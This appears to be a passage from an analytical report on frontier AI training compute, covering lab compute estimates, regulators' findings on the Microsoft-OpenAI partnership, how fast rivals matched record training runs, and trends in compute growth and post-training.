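Google DeepMind's computing power is much harder to estimate because the lab shares Google's chips. In May 2026, Epoch AI said it didn't know enough to measure how fast that power had grown. Its later estimates for the end of 2025 put OpenAI slightly ahead, but the ranges overlap so much that either lab could have had more.

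| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

xAI had the least computing of the five, yet its Grok 4 was the largest known run at the time. OpenAI already had nearly twice as much capacity at the end of 2024 as Colossus had the following March. It could have trained something larger than Grok 3, but it used its chips for other things. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent the whole of its first Colossus site to Anthropic, so the company with the record became a supplier to one without it.

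Google had far more hardware than any of these laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned around five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of the world's total. But about half of Google's machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Gemini. Search, advertising and other products took some of the rest, probably leaving DeepMind with slightly less than half of Google's capacity. These figures are for 2025 and can't show how Google divided its chips in 2020, but they do show that a company's leading laboratory may have less than half of the company's chips available to it.

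Even within a laboratory, the final training run takes only a small part of the computing. Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong, then estimated the cost of the final runs from the models' FLOP, using assumed prices and utilisation. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

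| Company | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12% |

The rest went on experiments, unreleased models and generating training data. The final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual FLOP, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Serving customers also takes computing. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, so the $500 million for final runs was about 7 per cent of that.

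The cluster that trained GPT-4 had 25,000 A100s, equal to about 7,900 H100s, or 8 per cent of the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2023. Most of the capacity Microsoft had supplied by then can't have gone into the record run. Some of it went into the experiments that made the run possible, and much of the rest ran ChatGPT.

### What the regulators found

Regulators in the United States and Britain examined the partnership and could demand documents that outside researchers never see. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company to supply information about their deals. Its staff published their findings a year later, with the most sensitive parts blacked out and many companies' names removed.

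The FTC's staff found that the deals required developers to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud, which the staff called circular spending. Some of the discounts on computing were much larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though the staff didn't know what other big customers had negotiated privately. The contracts and the work of moving software to different chips made it harder for developers to leave.

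Internal documents indicate that at least one of the companies believed only a few developers could scale beyond the best existing models, and saw cloud partnerships as an important way to get enough computing power to stay ahead. This supports the view that OpenAI needed a partner, although the evidence comes from a company with an interest in such deals.

The partnerships may also have held back other developers. One cloud company wrote internally in 2023 that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed GPUs for short periods. The FTC quotes a complaint in another internal document that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs at steep discounts. OpenAI's advantage over smaller rivals may therefore have come partly from computing power that those rivals couldn't get. This can't explain OpenAI's lead over Google, which had its own chips.

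In *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided the narrower legal question of whether Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI's policy to controlling it. The CMA opened the case in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and he returned within days with Microsoft's support.

The CMA concluded, and Microsoft accepted, that Microsoft had held "material influence" over OpenAI since 2019. The CMA also concluded that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft got less than an hour's notice of Altman's dismissal. It once had the right to appoint a director to the non-profit's board but never used it. Most importantly for the record of training runs, OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue.

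OpenAI still depended heavily on Microsoft. The CMA found that Microsoft could use its control of computing to put significant pressure on the company. OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence, but in September 2024 it described possible levers Microsoft had over five critical inputs. OpenAI was trying to loosen the partnership by then, so it had a reason to stress its dependence. The CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies, which makes its conclusion more convincing than either side's submissions.

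The decision came after Microsoft had given up some of its exclusivity, which the CMA said had influenced its conclusion. OpenAI was probably more dependent in 2022, when it trained GPT-4 and Microsoft was both its exclusive cloud provider and by far its largest investor. Neither regulator tried to estimate what OpenAI would have achieved without the partnership.

### Whether Microsoft should share the credit

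If Microsoft shared the credit for GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, its time in the lead between July 2012 and December 2023 would rise from 78 days to 784. That would be more than any other organisation except Google.

GPT-4 is the best case for sharing the credit between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft paid for a machine that OpenAI couldn't have bought, helped design it, and gave OpenAI priority over its own researchers. It also took a financial risk, though perhaps a smaller one than it seems. The FTC quotes a document in which one cloud company reckoned it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if its partner couldn't raise enough money.

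A list of record holders should credit GPT-3 and GPT-4 to OpenAI alone, because OpenAI chose, designed and trained the models. If Microsoft shared the credit for supplying the machines, Google would also share the credit for many of Anthropic's models, and for OpenAI Five if OpenAI did rent Google's machines for it. Megatron-Turing NLG is different because Microsoft's own staff helped to train it.

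Microsoft should have a much larger place in the explanation of why the leader changed. "Assisted" is about right for GPT-3, which OpenAI could probably have trained more slowly on rented machines, but it understates Microsoft's role in GPT-4, which needed a cluster that only a very rich partner could provide.

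## What forecasters can learn from the changes of leader

Forecasters can use the list of record runs to estimate how long rivals take to match a leader and how fast the largest run grows. Both estimates are useful rough guides, but they depend heavily on a few uncertain figures.

### How long rivals took to catch up

The catch-up times below run from the publication of a record run to a rival's first model with at least as much training compute. The dates and compute figures come from Epoch AI's table. OpenAI's time to catch up with PaLM is measured to GPT-4, because the compute estimate for GPT-3.5 is too uncertain to call it a match.

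| Record run | Rival | Rival's model | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | AI21 Labs | Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 14 |
| GPT-3 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | Megatron-Turing NLG | 16 |
| GPT-3 | DeepMind | Gopher | 18 |
| GPT-3 | Google | GLaM | 19 |
| GPT-3 | Meta | OPT-175B | 23 |
| PaLM | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 11 |
| PaLM | Anthropic | Claude 2 | 15 |
| PaLM | Meta | Llama 3-70B | 24 |
| GPT-4 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 9 |
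| GPT-4 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 15 |
| GPT-4 | Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | 16 |
| GPT-4 | xAI | Grok-2 | 17 |

At least one company matched each record within 15 months, and several did within about two years. Some were newcomers, such as xAI, which matched GPT-4 nine months after Grok-1, its first model in the table. A forecast that GPT-3 or GPT-4 would go unmatched for five years would have been badly wrong, even allowing for any plausible error in the estimates.

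It is much harder to say whether rivals are catching up faster. Google took 19 months to match GPT-3's training compute and 9 to match GPT-4's, and Meta took 23 and 16, but they are the only companies with a time for both models. Google's 19 months is also uncertain. With FLAN's corrected figure of 3.6e23 FLOP, Google matched GPT-3 after 15 months. But the estimates for FLAN, GLaM and LaMDA are all only about 16 per cent above GPT-3's, and if all three are slightly too high, Google did not match GPT-3 until PaLM, after 22 months.

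An error in the compute estimate for GPT-4 would affect several catch-up times. The table below shows how many months each rival took to catch up if GPT-4's true compute was at the bottom of Epoch AI's range, at its central estimate, or at the top.

| Rival | GPT-4 at 8.2e24 FLOP | GPT-4 at 2.1e25 FLOP | GPT-4 at 4.4e25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Anthropic | 12 | 15 | No match by September 2025 |
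| Meta | 16 | 16 | 25 |
| xAI | 17 | 17 | 23 |

The estimate that Anthropic took 15 months to match GPT-4's training compute is doubtful even if the central estimate for GPT-4 is right. The table puts Claude 3 Opus, from March 2024, at 1.6e25 FLOP, slightly below GPT-4. But Epoch AI inferred that figure from benchmark scores, and describes the model as known to be similar to GPT-4 in training compute. If Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4, Anthropic took 12 months.

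Publication delays also distort the times. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies of GPT-3 and eight similar models, estimates that OpenAI could have published GPT-3 four months sooner and DeepMind could have published Gopher nine months sooner. Without those delays, the two models would have been published about 13 months apart instead of 18. DeepMind already had Gopher seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3.

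The list of catch-up times also leaves out companies that never caught up. In Epoch AI's table, which ends in September 2025, Amazon's largest model used less than a third as much compute as GPT-4, and Microsoft's largest run is still Megatron-Turing NLG. The average for companies that caught up therefore understates how long a typical competitor should expect to take.

The reasons for the delays are probably more useful to a forecaster than their average length. Rethink Priorities concluded that access to compute was the main obstacle for most developers of GPT-3-like models, followed by engineering expertise. DeepMind and Google already had both, but they didn't know how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with scale until GPT-3 was published.

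Followers also pay less. Rethink Priorities puts the final training run at about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B, Meta's replication two years later. By then, Meta had more efficient chips, and other developers had published better software and methods. But by the time Meta matched GPT-3, Google had published PaLM, which was trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

Rivals can also take longer to catch up when they have the chips but prefer to use them for something else. No other company's model had a published estimate of training compute as high as that of xAI's Grok 3 until OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 19 months later, although OpenAI had enough hardware for a larger run well before then. Another company may have reached that level sooner without disclosing it. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that one 2026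 model, probably Anthropic's Mythos 5, used 1.3e27 FLOP, which would be more than Astra used. This is only one forum writer's estimate.

### The 2018 trend and the apparent stall

*AI and compute*, by Amodei and Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. They thought this happened mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them. The largest runs in 2018 still used hardware that cost only a few million dollars, so they thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would end soon.

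OpenAI's chart of training compute ended with AlphaGo Zero, the largest run on it. In early 2021, Lyzhov's *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* added newer models to the chart. He found that the compute used in the largest runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, someone would have had to train a model with roughly 100 times GPT-3's compute, which Lyzhov thought would cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion. The first published run of that size was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, in December 2023.

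In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also concluded that the 2018 growth rate could not last and that a slowdown might already have begun. Its reasons included the cost of training and the limited supply of AI chips.

Epoch AI's 2022 paper on compute trends offered a different explanation. For the period Amodei and Hernandez had studied, it found a doubling time of 3.7 months across 31 models, so their calculation was sound. But it argued that they had combined two trends. The training compute of ordinary models doubled roughly every six months throughout. In late 2015 companies began a separate series of much larger runs, starting with AlphaGo, whose compute doubled about every ten months. A single line through both groups rises too steeply because the large runs appear only in the later years.

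### How one run can change the trend

A record stands until someone beats it, so one very large run makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. The simplest way to measure growth uses only the first and last records of a period:

annual growth = (last record ÷ first record)^(1 ÷ years)

The table below applies this to the periods before and after AlphaGo Zero's publication in October 2017. The first period starts with Google's July 2012 record, and the second ends with Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

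| AlphaGo Zero's compute | Growth before October 2017 | Growth from then to December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4e23 FLOP, with self-play | 12.4 times a year | 2.3 times a year |
| 6.5e20 FLOP, without self-play | 5.9 times a year | 4.3 times a year |

Growth in record training compute appears to collapse after 2017 if self-play is counted, because AlphaGo Zero then holds the record. If self-play is excluded, the record in October 2017 is GNMT's 6.6e21 FLOP, and growth slows only moderately.

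Leaving out self-play also removes most of the stall that Lyzhov found. On the revised figures, the record doubled about five times between May 2018 and early 2021, compared with about seven times in the three years before. This count excludes the doubtful entry for SNM-skip.

Even the moderate slowdown depends on the figure for Google's 2012 run, which could be as high as 5e19 FLOP. If it was that high, the record grew by a factor of only 2.5 a year before October 2017, and growth sped up afterwards.

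In its 2022 paper, Epoch AI cautioned against fitting trends to record runs for this reason. With AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero included, there were seven records from 2016 to 2022, with a doubling time of 8.5 months and a 95 per cent interval of 2.3 to 19.3 months. Excluding the two systems raised the number of records to nine, because some smaller runs then qualified. The doubling time fell to 7.5 months, and the trend line fitted much better.

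In 2024 Epoch AI fitted its trend to every model that had been among the ten largest when it came out. This is a better method, because one unusual run has less influence on the line. Growth from 2010 to May 2024 averaged 5.3 times a year, with a slowdown around 2018. But the two AlphaGo systems still affected the rate after the slowdown:

- without them, it was 4.2 times a year, with a 90 per cent interval of 3.6 to 4.9;
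- with them, it was 3.3 times a year, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.1.

Over five years, the higher rate gives growth of about 1,300-fold and the lower one about 390-fold. Epoch AI preferred the higher rate because most of the two systems' compute had gone into simulated games. On Epoch AI's revised figures, AlphaGo Zero was the fifth-largest run in the table when it came out, so including it should now make little difference. The higher rate, 4.2, is therefore the better estimate if self-play is excluded, but if self-play counts, the record did stall between 2017 and 2020.

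Epoch AI tentatively attributes the rest of the slowdown to the time it takes to build large dedicated clusters. Early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware already available, so researchers could scale up quickly, but runs beyond about 1e22 FLOP needed such clusters.

### Growth by company

Epoch AI's 2024 analysis also measured growth within three companies, using the models that had ranked among each company's ten largest. It counted Google and DeepMind as one company.

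| Company | Period, to May 2024 | Growth per year | 90 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | From August 2017 | 5 times | 3 to 10 |
| Google and DeepMind | From July 2012 | 5 times | 4 to 6 |
| Meta | From July 2015 | 7 times | 5 to 10 |

OpenAI's rate is half the tenfold growth implied by Cottier and colleagues' study. Much of the difference comes from the starting point. Growth in the study starts near 2e19 FLOP, while Epoch AI's 2024 sample begins with a Dota 2 system from August 2017, listed at 6.0e20 FLOP in the current table. From that system to GPT-4, OpenAI's largest run grew 6.5 times a year. For the five main GPT models alone, the rate is 10.9 times a year, but the interval of 4 to 63 is too wide to be useful.

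Companies whose largest training runs grow at the same average rate can still overtake each other often, because the growth comes in jumps. Meta's largest run stayed below 1e24 FLOP until April 2024, then rose almost tenfold with Llama 3-70B.

With training compute growing fivefold a year, a run published eleven months after PaLM would be expected to use 4.6 times as much compute as PaLM, and GPT-4 used 8.4 times as much. Gemini 1.0 Ultra came out nine months after GPT-4 and used 2.4 times as much compute, less than the 3.2 times expected from the same trend. So more than half of GPT-4's lead over PaLM, on a logarithmic scale, and all of Gemini's lead over GPT-4 are about what we would expect from whichever company published next. Who holds the record today is therefore weak evidence of who will hold it in a year.

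### How well the growth rates predict

Epoch AI tested its 2024 estimate that training compute grows four to five times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3. The projections were close to the compute used for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. But the data behind the estimate already included both models, so this was not a real forecast. Someone forecasting in mid-2020 would have had to choose among very different growth rates.

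| Growth per year | Source of the rate | Largest run projected for March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 times | Notable models, 2010 to June 2020 | 8e24 FLOP |
| 6.9 times | Models in the top ten, 2010 to June 2020 | 7e25 FLOP |
| 11.5 times | *AI and compute*, 2018 | 2.9e26 FLOP |

GPT-4's training compute is estimated at 2.1e25 FLOP. The first two rates give projections on either side of that estimate, one almost nine times the other. The 2018 rate gives a projection about 14 times the estimate.

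Epoch AI's more recent figures are close to those from 2024. Its table shows training compute for notable models growing 4.4 times a year since 2010. *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts growth for frontier language models since 2020 at five times a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months, with a 90 per cent interval of four to six times a year.

The record for the largest training run grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-6 Astra, which is estimated at 9.4e26 FLOP. That is slower than the fivefold yearly growth of a line fitted to the five largest models at each date. Fivefold yearly growth from GPT-3 would have produced a run of about 8e27 FLOP by September 2026, more than eight times Astra's estimate. Much of the difference arises because GPT-3 was far larger than other language models in 2020, so a line that starts there rises less steeply.

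The growth of training clusters gives a similar rate. *Slowdown After 2028*, another forum post, compares the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips expected at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Together, the newer chips would be about 160 times as fast, which means growth of 3.55 times a year. The comparison isn't fully independent support, because OpenAI also trained Astra in Texas, apparently at the same site.

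A forecaster projecting the largest known run from its present size should probably use a growth rate between 3.5 and 5. There are reasons to expect slower growth later. Epoch AI estimates that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, and that this contribution may end around 2027. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that bigger projects take longer to build, and that investors will want some return before paying for the next step.

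### What the largest run no longer predicts well

The largest training run has become a poor guide to which model is best. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a little over five months after GPT-4.5, probably took less compute to train but performed better on many useful tasks. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to post-training, the stage after a model has learned from a large body of text. Much of this stage is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and is adjusted to make successful attempts more likely.

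Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods then made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

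Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI. Had training compute grown fivefold each year, the largest run would have become about 56 times larger over that period. Progress in capabilities didn't slow with the growth in leading models' compute. Epoch AI's index of scores on many benchmarks has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning model in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models not trained to reason.

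However, the saving from post-training could not keep growing for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1 per cent of pretraining compute, it would equal pretraining after eight months, and further growth would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5. GPT-6 Astra is now estimated to have taken more than four times as much, which would make the prediction correct.

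Reinforcement learning for language models also raises the same counting problem as AlphaGo Zero's games, because a model has to generate attempts before it can learn from them. If it learns from every attempt, counting the compute used to generate them adds about a third to the compute for the updates, as with AlphaStar. If the developer discards most attempts, counting that compute adds much more.

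The size of a company's largest run is an even worse guide to how much work its models can do after training. Reasoning models use extra compute for each answer, and none of it appears in the training total. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Anthropic, which has no confirmed record run, is increasing its spending on compute faster than OpenAI.

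These changes also make the list of record runs harder to maintain. Epoch AI doesn't estimate reasoning models' training compute from their benchmark scores, because the extra compute they use when answering may change how scores relate to training compute. Its list of models above 1e25 FLOP therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, has two different estimates, 6.4e25 FLOP in that list and 2.1e26 in the main table.
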